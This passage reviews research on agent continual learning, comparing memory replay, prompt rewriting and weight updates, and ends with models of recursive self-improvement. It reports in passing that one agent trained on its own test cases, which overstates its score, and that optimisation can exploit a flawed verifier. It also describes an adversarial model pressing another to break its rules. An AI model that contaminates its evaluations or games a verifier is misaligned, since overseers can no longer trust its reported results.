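| Records kept in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |

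Distillation kept 65% of the benefit that the records gave on software tasks and 93% on games. Fine-tuning directly on the records barely helped, perhaps because it also teaches the model to repeat its mistakes and detours. The distilled model did far better than a model trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. The PPO model solved 17.7% of the software tasks and used 9.6 times as many attempts. That ratio may overstate the difference, because Gou and colleagues counted every attempt in PPO's training run, even if its best score came earlier.

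These scores are for tasks the agent had already practised, and the records for the software tasks included a successful attempt. On 494 other software tasks, distillation raised the success rate only from 4.6% to 8.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting to the practised tasks, though the smaller gain extended to unfamiliar code repositories.

On-policy distillation almost completely failed here. On two of the games, it recovered 9.1% and 0.4% of the benefit, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% when the teacher wrote the text. Gou and colleagues suspect that a student without the records rarely reaches the situations where the teacher's advice matters. SDPO's student already solved more than a quarter of its problems, so its own attempts were a better starting point.

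### Training on a better way of working

The context can also include instructions for organising the model's work. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* presents MASS, a method in which the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model first writes a workflow for a research task. The workflow divides the task among copies of the model and specifies what each copy reports and to which others. The model runs the workflow, compares the result with its best so far and revises the workflow. It then runs the best workflow 18 times and ranks the results, and the top 15 runs become training data. The researchers remove the workflow from the prompts before training, so the model has to learn to organise the work without being given one. The second cycle repeats the process with the trained model.

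Training used 119 attempts at eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. When nobody told it to delegate, the model gave work to a copy of itself in 1 of 110 attempts before training and in 87 of 110 after two training cycles. On three new research tasks, outside AI judges preferred its work to the original model's 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Results on public benchmarks were more mixed.

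| Benchmark | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (research papers, out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (research projects, out of 1) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (data modelling, normalised score) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
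| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The largest gain was on MLR-Bench, and it came from the model delivering 50 of 60 papers instead of 31, since a missing paper scored zero. The average score of the papers it did deliver fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. Scores on the two coding benchmarks also fell, but by little more than the variation between runs.

Much of the workflows' gains did not transfer to the weights. After one cycle, the model working without a workflow beat the best workflow-guided attempts in only 17.3% of judgements. But the training did improve the model's workflows. When the original model carried out the trained model's workflows, the results beat those from its own workflows 64% of the time. This test is similar to the swap test that was inconclusive for AIDE², and its result is better evidence of recursive improvement than a rising task score.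 However, the test doesn't isolate planning, because the trained model had also run and judged the drafts while developing its workflows.

A model can also learn to use a memory that stays outside its weights. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of similar AppWorld tasks. The model could save a function while doing one task and call it in the next. If it solved both and reused a function, it received an extra point for each task on top of the usual reward for success. This rewarded the model for writing a useful skill even though the benefit came later.

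AppWorld groups its tasks in threes. The trained agent solved all three tasks in 60.7% of groups and wrote 1,475 tokens per task, compared with 51.8% and 3,613 tokens for an agent trained with GRPO and no library. Two conditions made this easier. Wang and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model on examples from more advanced models, because it couldn't use the library well enough to learn from its own attempts. The harness also had information about which tasks belonged together, which removed the need to search for the right skill.

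### What can be lost on the way

Models can be much worse at using knowledge stored in their weights than the same knowledge given in context. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on invented facts, for example that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required using the facts, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A lenient grader accepted any answer that stated the fact, and a strict one required the right conclusion. The gap between the two scores measures how often a model can recite a fact without using it.

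After training that repeated the same statement, the gap was 27.4 points. Training on 24 differently worded prompts reduced it to 5.4 points, even though none of them applied the fact to a new situation. Repeating one sentence for longer didn't help. A developer who wants the database agent to learn where renewals are stored should therefore train it on many phrasings of the note.

Later training can also undo what earlier training achieved, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training on task A has given it weights of (1, 0), so that it correctly outputs 1 for the input (1, 0). Task B requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 1). Training on B alone changes both weights equally and stops at (0.5, −0.5), which gives the right answer for B but lowers the answer for A to 0.5. Weights of (1, −1) would have solved both tasks, but training didn't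 find them because nothing in task B's data penalised the damage to A. Mixing in old examples, called *replay*, would have led to those weights, but it requires keeping the examples.

O'Neill and colleagues measured forgetting by training a model on 20 facts, one after another, and then testing it on the first 19.

| Training method for every fact | Accuracy on earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement repeated | 1% |
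| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, two versions | 27% and 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

Context distillation did worse than ordinary training on varied examples here, so it isn't a general remedy for forgetting. The training method for the later facts mattered most. When the researchers trained those facts with repeated statements, accuracy on an earlier fact was 8% to 9%, regardless of how the model had learned it. When they used varied examples, accuracy was 44% to 48%. The varied examples may have helped partly because they changed the weights less.

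Even for facts the model could no longer use at all, the original statement kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. Most of the wrong answers contained a fact the model had learned later. The July version of the paper, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), reports that putting a forgotten fact in the prompt restored accuracy to 77–80%, and concludes that context is the reliable place for facts that must survive later training. The revised abstract and conclusion no longer include this claim. Invented facts that contradict a model's knowledge are also a hard case.

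Forgetting is often milder when training improves a skill. Training Qwen3-8B on programming tasks with SDPO lowered its average on tests of other abilities from 43.5 to 42.4, while GRPO lowered it to 41.8. But the SDPO run covered one kind of task, and an agent that trained on its experience every week would risk more forgetting each time.

### Whether stored text is enough

Because of these losses, developers might prefer to leave an agent's weights unchanged. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that this has a drawback. They compare an agent with a frozen model to a novice who keeps adding to a notebook. The agent's work may improve as its notes accumulate, but without them it is exactly as able as on its first day. They cite research on physics students in which beginners grouped problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane,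 while experts grouped them by the principle involved.

Their formal argument concerns new combinations of familiar ideas. With k ideas there are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the memory holds solutions to n pairs, which the agent always gets right, and the frozen model can work out at most a share a of the others from retrieved examples. To reach an accuracy of g, the memory needs

n ≥ N(g − a)/(1 − a)

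With 100 ideas there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 0.6 and the target is 0.9, the memory must hold 3,713 of them. Training on far fewer might be enough if one simple rule covers all the pairs, because the model could learn the rule.

The argument depends on the value of a. If the frozen model can work out the rule from its context and get 90% of new pairs right, it needs no stored pairs, and Xu and colleagues accept that their argument does not apply in that case. Strong models can now do this in at least some settings. To get its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games with frozen weights. The argument is more persuasive for smaller models and for specialised fields where a model reasons poorly from examples.

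Letta, a company that sells memory systems for agents, argues for learning in text. People can read what an agent has learned, correct it and restore an earlier version. A developer who switches models can also keep the notes, but loses anything trained into the old model's weights. Training one model on many users' experience could leak private information between them, and a separate model for each user is hard to maintain. Letta has a commercial interest in this view, but experiments with banking rules and medical skills show that stored text can help a different model.

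Letta agrees that piling up raw records is a poor way to learn, and proposes that agents reorganise their notes between sessions. Xu and colleagues answer that better notes still leave "a well-organized novice". They are right about the model without its notes, but a user whose agent always has them may not care. What the model can do without notes matters when the harness fails to retrieve the right one or the task needs more notes than fit in the context.

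Both sides would use both mechanisms. Letta expects agents eventually to distil their notes into weights for efficiency, and Xu and colleagues would keep changing or private information in text. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in one design. New experience goes into a long-term memory, where the agent can use it immediately. Occasionally, when the agent is idle, training moves general knowledge into the model, and the system deletes or compresses memories that are no longer useful. Rare updates limit forgetting, and moving knowledge into the model keeps the memory from growing indefinitely. The paper proposes this design but doesn't test it as a whole.

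The database agent would keep the name "subs_v2" in a note, because someone may rename the table, while the habit of listing the tables first would go into its weights. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to check whether retraining is worthwhile. Agents built on the same model would learn ideas separately and then face new combinations of them. Some would use retrieved notes, some retraining and some both, all on equal budgets. If the frozen agents consistently matched the retrained ones in some field, Xu and colleagues would give up their claim about performance in that field.

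## Direct comparisons of context and weight updates

Studies of stored text and studies of retraining usually use different models, tasks and feedback, so comparing their results can't show which approach works better. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues from Apple and UC San Diego removed most of these differences by testing both approaches with the same model, the same grader, and the same tasks in the same order.

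### One model and four streams of tasks

The agents used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and worked through four streams of related tasks, 109 in all. One stream had 22 issues to fix in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. Another had 21 AppWorld tasks that involve files, and a third had 22 measurements to make in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. The longest had 44 faulty SQL queries to repair, all for one financial database. The researchers ran each stream in five random orders.

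On each task, the agent first made 16 attempts using whatever it had learned so far, and its score was the share that succeeded. It then learned from the grader's verdicts, made 16 more attempts at the same task as practice, learned again and moved on to the next task. Because the agent was scored on each task before learning from it, any gain over the stateless baseline had to come from earlier tasks.

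In the context method, plain replay, the harness put complete past attempts and their outcomes into the context, up to about 76,000 tokens. The researchers tried four rules for choosing the attempts, and the best one kept a single success per task and stopped adding when the space was full. The weight methods were GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, and SDPO, which trains the model towards the choices it would make with feedback in its context. Both trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

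| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Best replay | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Best replay and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Best replay and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

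Replay alone raised the mean by 20.6 points and GRPO alone by 8.2. The researchers picked the best replay rule after seeing the results, but even the worst of the four reached 43.5%, so replay's lead doesn't depend on that choice. The result is consistent with Continual Learning Bench, where keeping the full history did better on average than most dedicated memory systems.

Adding GRPO to the best replay rule gained another 2.2 points. The combination did better in four of the five task orders, but it lowered the AppWorld score, so the evidence for this gain is modest. GRPO added 6.3 points to a rule that also kept failed attempts, bringing it to 49.8%, about the same as the best replay rule without training. GRPO may therefore have made up for a poorer choice of memories.

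On the database tasks, GRPO scored 0.4 points higher than the best replay rule, which is effectively a tie because each score had a standard error of more than a point. Replay led on every other stream. GRPO made eight updates per task, so it made 352 on the longer database stream, about twice as many as on any other. The extra updates may have helped it catch up, although the database tasks were also of a different kind from the others.

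### Fewer searches and fewer checks

Replay helped partly by sparing the agent from re-exploring the same surroundings. On AppWorld, the agent normally reads documentation to learn how to call each app. With past attempts in its context, these lookups fell almost to zero as the stream went on. The agent also searched less code in xarray and looked around fewer times in the laboratory. Its attempts became shorter, and more of them finished within the turn limit. GRPO without replay changed these habits much less.

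With replay, the agent also began to skip steps it still needed, increasingly submitting SQL without running a single test query. The database layout is the same for every task, so the agent only has to learn it once. But it has to test each new repair, because earlier attempts don't show whether that repair works.

Adding GRPO restored many of the checks, while the number of lookups stayed low. Querying on the database tasks first declined, then recovered towards the baseline's level. On xarray, the agent more often ran the same test before and after an edit. One AppWorld task was to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt with replay alone, the agent asked three roommates for $31.25 each and submitted without rereading the requests. In an attempt with GRPO added, it calculated the correct share of $29.75 and reread the requests before submitting. The agent succeeded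 in 10 of 16 attempts with replay alone and in all 16 with GRPO added.

Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that GRPO restores checks because it makes every action in a better-scoring attempt more likely, including the checks. SDPO's teacher is given a successful attempt or the grader's feedback, so it has less need to explore, and they suggest that the student may learn to explore less as well.

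They also didn't force or block any checks to see whether success changed. On the electricity bill, the agent read the requests back in only 7 of the 16 attempts with GRPO, and the other nine succeeded without this check. Checks also don't always help. On the last database task in one stream, the agent ran a test query in every attempt with GRPO alone and in none with replay alone, but all of these attempts failed, apparently because the grader required the rows in an order that the task had not stated.

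To find out how the learning was divided between memory and weights, the researchers took some of the agents that had used both methods and tested each part separately on tasks the agents had already practised. On xarray, one complete agent solved 43.8% of tasks, its adapter without the memory solved 32.1%, and its memory with the original weights solved 23.6%. On AppWorld, one agent's adapter alone did worse than the untrained model, while its memory alone kept most of the complete agent's performance. The complete agent beat both of its parts in all eight tests.

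Weight updates may matter more once the memory is full. The xarray memory filled up after about four tasks under the rule that kept the best attempt from every round and never deleted any. From the sixth task on, adding GRPO raised success from 39.2% to 43.5%, though part of this gain could come from training on the first five tasks. GRPO did not raise success on those later tasks when the harness deleted old attempts to make room for new ones.

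These results come from one small model with small adapters, on streams of only 21 to 44 tasks. Replay with GRPO also came first on two additional streams, of 32 and 64 tasks, beating replay alone by 6.4 and 4.3 points, but the researchers ran each in only one order. A larger model might use its context better or gain more from training. SDPO made only three updates per task, which may partly explain its poor results. The agents also had at least 32 attempts at every task and a reliable grader, whereas a real user usually asks once and may never say whether the answer was right.

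### A rewritten prompt against reinforcement learning

GRPO used at most 1,408 attempts on each of the four main streams, which is few for reinforcement learning. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gave GRPO 24,000 attempts per task and still found that rewriting prompts worked better on most tasks.

GEPA starts with a basic prompt for each model call in a system and leaves the weights unchanged. It runs the system on a few training tasks and collects the trajectories, the scores and any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message. A model reads this material, identifies which instructions caused problems and rewrites one of the prompts. GEPA then reruns the same tasks. If the score improves, it tests the new version on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.

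One of the systems searches Wikipedia more than once to answer a question. The starting prompt for its second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version explains that the first search often covers one part of the question and that the second should look for the missing part. For example, if the first search found the population of a parish but the question is about the whole region, the next query should name the region.

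To choose which version to edit, GEPA records which versions have the highest score on each validation task and drops any that another version equals or beats on every task. It then picks among the rest in proportion to how many tasks they lead. If version A leads on six tasks and version B on two, GEPA chooses A three times as often, but B's approach stays in the search. On four benchmarks, this rule gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always editing the version with the best average score.

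The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. HoVer requires checking claims against several documents, IFBench tests how well a model follows instructions, and PUPA requires using an outside model without revealing private information. The last two tasks in the table are mathematics.

| Task | Start | GRPO, 24,000 attempts | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
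| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA, which revises prompts, gained 9.6 points on average with about a sixth as many attempts as GRPO, which updates weights and gained 3.7. Most of GEPA's attempts went to validation. It needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best prompts, but developers still have to run the validation. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model can learn more from a written explanation of a failure than from a single score. GRPO did better on AIME, perhaps because it is easier to describe in a prompt what to search for than how to solve a competition problem.

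The prompts written for Qwen3-8B also worked for GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2.

Much longer training can reverse the result. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), including two of GEPA's developers, compared the two routes, again on Qwen3-8B. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, a GEPA prompt raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, and reinforcement learning to 41.4%. On a hard version of HoVer, the prompt raised accuracy from 2.6% to 10.1%, and reinforcement learning to 19.7%.

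The training method resembled GRPO and used 256 attempts per step. At the 1,100-step comparison on CodeIO, it had made about 280,000 attempts, nearly 12 times as many as GRPO had in the GEPA experiments. The tasks and settings also differed, so the number of attempts may not be the whole explanation. But the two sets of results fit a pattern in which prompts improve quickly and then level off, while training keeps improving the model.

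### When the environment changes

A deployed agent may encounter new subjects, or its knowledge may go out of date. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B and found that the best one depended on what had changed.

In the first comparison, the model moved through tool use, finance and biology in turn. GEPA's accuracy on finance questions rose by almost 40 points during the finance stage, then fell nearly all the way back during the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version, was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

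GEPA's loss came partly from the set-up, in which each stage rewrote the previous stage's prompt. A harness could have saved the finance prompt and reloaded it for finance questions. Weights are harder to divide by subject, though developers can keep a separate adapter for each one.

The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts but got worse on facts that had stayed the same. SDFT had been stable across subjects, but its score on unchanged facts fell further than GEPA's, from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. GRPO made the largest gain of any training method in a single period.

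Many of the edits in this test were trivial, such as format changes, so the researchers also made a cleaner version. On that version, SDFT no longer made the model worse on unchanged facts, but it didn't teach it the changed ones either. GRPO scored about 0.22 on changed facts in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

In the third test, models predicted whether a company's share price would rise in the month after its annual report. The signal is weak and the market changes from year to year. GRPO and GEPA both did worse on later years after training, while SDFT reached about 62%. Each year had only 50 test reports, so a model that guessed could easily score seven points above or below 50%, and the 62% is weak evidence of skill.

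The clearest win for weight updates was in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 100 scenarios gave Qwen3-8B a set of complicated rules. Another model then tried over several turns to make Qwen3-8B break them, and changed its attacks as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B went through each scenario only once, as it would in deployment, so the researchers couldn't use GRPO.

| Method | Scenarios not yet met | All scenarios, at the end |
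|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% |
| Past examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The last column includes scenarios the model had already trained on, so the middle column is the better test of what it had learned. SDPO still more than doubled the score of the agent with examples in its context. It also lost fewer points on earlier scenarios as training continued (4.2 compared with 8.9). Fallah and colleagues kept each attempt available for up to 50 updates, which let SDPO learn more from a single try.

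SDPO came first here but last in Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison. The two experiments used different models, tasks and training recipes, so comparing them can't isolate the reason, but one likely factor is what the agent had to learn. A past attempt can show an agent how to call an app, and the same call will work next time. To resist a persistent attacker, an agent has to handle new arguments, and a record of old ones may not teach it to do that.

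### Changing both at once

Tiwari and colleagues tried to combine the speed of prompt rewriting with the longer gains of training. Every six training steps, GEPA evolves up to eight prompts for the current version of the model. For the next six steps, the model attempts each problem with all the prompts, and the reinforcement learning algorithm compares the attempts as one group. The model can then learn from a good approach even if only one prompt produced it.

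This method reached 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on the hard version of HoVer, about 2 and 3 points above training alone. Running GEPA once and then training with that prompt gave 41.5% and 19.3%, no better than training alone. Giving the single prompt a much larger GEPA budget on HoVer didn't help either, so the benefit came from revising the prompts as the model changed.

An experiment with an artificial puzzle shows why context and weight updates can help each other. The model had to find a path between two points in a network. It almost never succeeded at first, so training alone had little to learn from and made almost no progress for about 250 steps. GEPA could use information about where each path had gone wrong to write better prompts. These prompts produced some successes by about step 50, and the model then improved quickly with training.

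The combination also left the model better able to learn new tasks. In one run, the researchers changed the task every 200 steps. Both methods started the second task, CodeIO, at 18.5% accuracy. Training alone reached 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%. Tiwari and colleagues think the prompts store details that training would otherwise write into the weights. At the same accuracy, the combined method's outputs had drifted up to 70% less from the original model's than those from training alone.

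On CodeIO, the method matched the best score of training alone in a third as many steps, but each step took twice as long, so it saved about a third of the time. It also used GPT-5.2, a stronger outside model, to write the prompt edits, which was help that training alone did not have. On mathematics, nearly all of the gain came from the weight updates. The researchers suspect that the model they used there was poor at following instructions.

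*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) changes the harness as well as the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the trajectories of an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, then either rewrites the agent's harness or starts a training run. In all three reported tasks, Claude edited the harness until progress stalled and then turned to training.

| Task | Start | Best after harness edits | Best after training as well |
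|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up graphics-processor code (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (quality score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The speed scores correspond to a fall in running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds after training began. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that each method reaches improvements the other can't. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never trained the model without the harness edits or spent the same extra computing on more harness edits. On the criminal charges task, the agent also ran its training attempts on the test cases, so the 70.1% may overstate how well it would do on new cases.

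The gene-activity result illustrates the problem. After training, the agent added two lines of code that rounded its estimates to whole numbers and removed negative ones. No earlier version of the harness had done this. The search over harnesses had missed the idea, even though a harness could have expressed it in one sentence of a prompt.

Combining harness edits with training also doesn't protect against a bad verifier. Hebbar and colleagues warn that both methods optimize for the same score, so they may converge on a combination of harness and weights that does well on that verifier but breaks when either one changes.

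### Conditions that favour each route

Cost also depends on how often developers will use what the agent has learned. Suppose a stored history adds 15 cents to each of the database agent's tasks, and a $300 training run would make that history unnecessary. Training would pay for itself after 2,000 tasks if the database didn't change first. But training might not replace the history completely, since Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents did worse whenever they lost their memory.

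The table shows when each route looks stronger. The evidence comes mostly from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the cost row relies on the arithmetic above as well as experiments.

| Condition | Favours context | Favours weight updates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Up to a few thousand | Tens or hundreds of thousands, though 100 were enough to improve resistance to attacks | Agrawal and colleagues; Tiwari and colleagues; Fallah and colleagues |
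| Shared structure | Tasks reuse the same facts, tools or procedures | Tasks call for a habit that must work in unfamiliar cases | Mirtaheri and colleagues; Fallah and colleagues |
| Type of feedback | Written explanations of failures, or one success to copy | Reliable scores for many attempts, or written feedback with SDPO | Agrawal and colleagues; Harrington and colleagues; Fallah and colleagues |
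| Length of deployment | Short, or with facts that developers must be able to correct | Long and stable, with more experience than the context can hold | Mirtaheri and colleagues, from limited evidence |
| Cost per use | Few later tasks, or a short text | Many later tasks that would each need a long history | Arithmetic above; Mirtaheri and colleagues on the loss without memory |

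## How fast improvement can build up

A database agent can write a note within seconds of a failure, while a company may take months to train a new model. The faster process doesn't always lead to more improvement, because the total depends on how much each round adds compared with the round before it.

### Speed and ceiling

Suppose the first round adds g units of performance and each later round adds a fixed fraction q of the previous gain. After n rounds, the total gain is

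G(n) = g + gq + gq² + … + gqⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

If q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a ceiling of g/(1 − q). Shorter rounds bring the total near this ceiling sooner but don't raise it.

For example, an agent that revises its notes every hour, with a first gain of 10 units and a q of 0.5, gains 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 units in its first five hours, a total of about 19 out of a possible 20. A model that is retrained every month, with the same first gain and a q of 0.9, gains about 41 out of a possible 100 units in five months. After one month, the agent with notes is ahead by about 20 units to 10, but the retrained model overtakes it in the third month.

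Real gains don't shrink by exactly the same fraction each round, but the formula can still give a rough idea of how much improvement is left. R-Quest, which trains a model on maths questions it writes itself, gained 5.4 points in its first five rounds and 0.3 in the next five. If the ratio were constant, q would be about 0.56, and the score after ten rounds would already be practically at the ceiling.

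The next table shows the total gain for four values of q, always with a first gain of 10.

| Rounds | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 | q = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 41 | 50 | 61 |
| 12 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 214 |
| 24 | 20 | 92 | 240 | 885 |

When q is 1, the gains stay the same size and total improvement has no limit. When q is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. But after five rounds, a process with a q of 0.9 looks similar to one with a q of 1.1, and most experiments on self-improving agents stop at about that point.

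Gains usually shrink because an agent fixes its easiest failures first. For q to reach 1, something must offset this. The improver could get better, as when the database agent rewrites its note-taking instruction. New tasks could also supply new things to learn, or the company could spend more on each round. Increased spending can keep q above 1 for years, but the process reinforces itself only if the improvements pay for the extra spending.

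Rounds can also get shorter. If every round adds 10 units but takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes a month, ten rounds take about 6.5 months instead of ten. If each round includes an experiment that takes a week to run, no round can be shorter than a week.

A percentage score can't exceed 100, so its gains must eventually shrink even if the agent's abilities keep growing. To detect acceleration, researchers need an open-ended measure, such as how much computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance.

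### Whether gains continue over a long run

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, tested frozen agents on a much longer series of work than most studies do. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks for 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and each level builds on the earlier ones. In one task, an engineer looks after an old processor design. The agent works out which recent fixes affect the company's chips, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, checks the security of the result and then writes a notice for customers.

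An agent works through all 120 tasks in a fixed order, and its harness can carry notes and skills from one task to the next. At each level, an evaluation agent checks the work against an average of about 27 requirements. Missing any one of them fails the level and ends the task, and the levels the agent never reached count as failed. Zhao and colleagues ran the exam once with a single submission per level, and again with a second chance, in which the agent learned what category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work.

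The best of the 17 combinations of model and harness tested, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission and 47.7% with two. With two submissions, the median pass rate was 62.5% at the first level, but the median share of tasks completed through the fifth level was 8.3%.

The rules of the exam would produce a similar drop on their own, so the drop doesn't show that improvement is running out. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each level would complete all five only 9.5% of the time. The later levels are also harder, with an average of 37 requirements at the fifth level and 19 at the first. If an agent met every requirement with the same probability, a 62.5% pass rate with 19 requirements would fall to 40% with 37.

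Among tasks in which agents had passed every earlier level, the median pass rate rose from 55% at the second level to 80% at the fifth. The agents may have been learning as they went, but the tasks in which they reached the later levels were also the ones that suited them best. The median system reached the fifth level in only 14 tasks.

A stateless baseline would help separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues describe this comparison but didn't run it, so their scores don't show how much the agents gained from experience. The second chance raised the median system's score by 5.3 points, but that gain comes largely from retrying the same work. Continual Learning Bench did include a stateless baseline and found real gains, but its main figure is an average over each series, which doesn't show how the gains changed within a series. None of these experiments shows a frozen agent's gains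 holding steady or growing over hundreds of tasks.

An agent's notes may not need to keep producing gains if new models arrive often enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on agent memory, imagines a model with a million-token context, half of it available for notes. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each would fill that space in 50 days. By then, the developer might have released a better model, which would start with the notes and condense them. In this scenario, the notes hold knowledge about a particular job, and general intelligence improves only with the next model. The hourly process above would level off near 20 units, then start again from a higher level with each new model.

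### Research as a third route

Agents can also produce research, such as a faster program, a better training method or an experimental result. Engineers can use these outputs to make the next model better or cheaper to build, without adding them to an agent's context or a model's training data.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is an early example. Engineers give it a program, mark the parts it may change and supply code that scores the result. Gemini models propose changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the models draw on the best versions when they propose more changes. The search resembles the ones that rewrite an agent's harness, but it can work on any program that can be scored automatically.

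One of these programs was a *kernel* (a small routine for an AI chip) that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The matrices don't fit in the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel splits them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size, which made the kernel 23% faster on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so Gemini models helped speed up the training of later Gemini models.

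Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes, which is why a 23% kernel speedup cut total training time by only 1%. A kernel that does 23% more work per second finishes in about 19% less time. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

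A faster kernel also doesn't by itself make the next search more productive. The company has to use the saved computing time to build a better model, and that model has to find better improvements. The swap test of AIDE²'s improved agent left a similar question open.

### The condition for software to speed itself up

Thousands of results like AlphaEvolve's add up to what researchers call software progress. They often measure it by how much less computing a model needs to reach a given performance. Whether this progress could accelerate without more chips depends on r, the number of times software capability doubles when research effort doubles.

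Suppose AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is more than 1, the doubled effort leads to more than one further doubling of software, and progress accelerates. An economic model of research named after the economist Charles Jones makes this precise:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Here A is software capability and E is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and r is λ/β. When AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β).

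Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and the fifth doubling takes about 9 months. If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and the fifth doubling takes about 18 months. Progress continues in the second case because the AI researchers keep working, but it keeps slowing down.

Measuring r is difficult. Estimates that use the number of published papers to measure research effort have central values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but they are so uncertain that values below 1 are also plausible. Paper counts for one field also miss useful work from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a design that owes much to computer vision research. The counts also leave out much of what companies learn, because they don't publish it.

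OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in late 2022 gives another rough estimate. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. In natural logarithms, those growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If computing makes up two-thirds of research effort and staff one-third,

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

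This estimate of r is so close to 1 that small errors in any of the figures would change whether it is above or below 1. It also leaves out the work of academics and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI used. Their efforts probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r.

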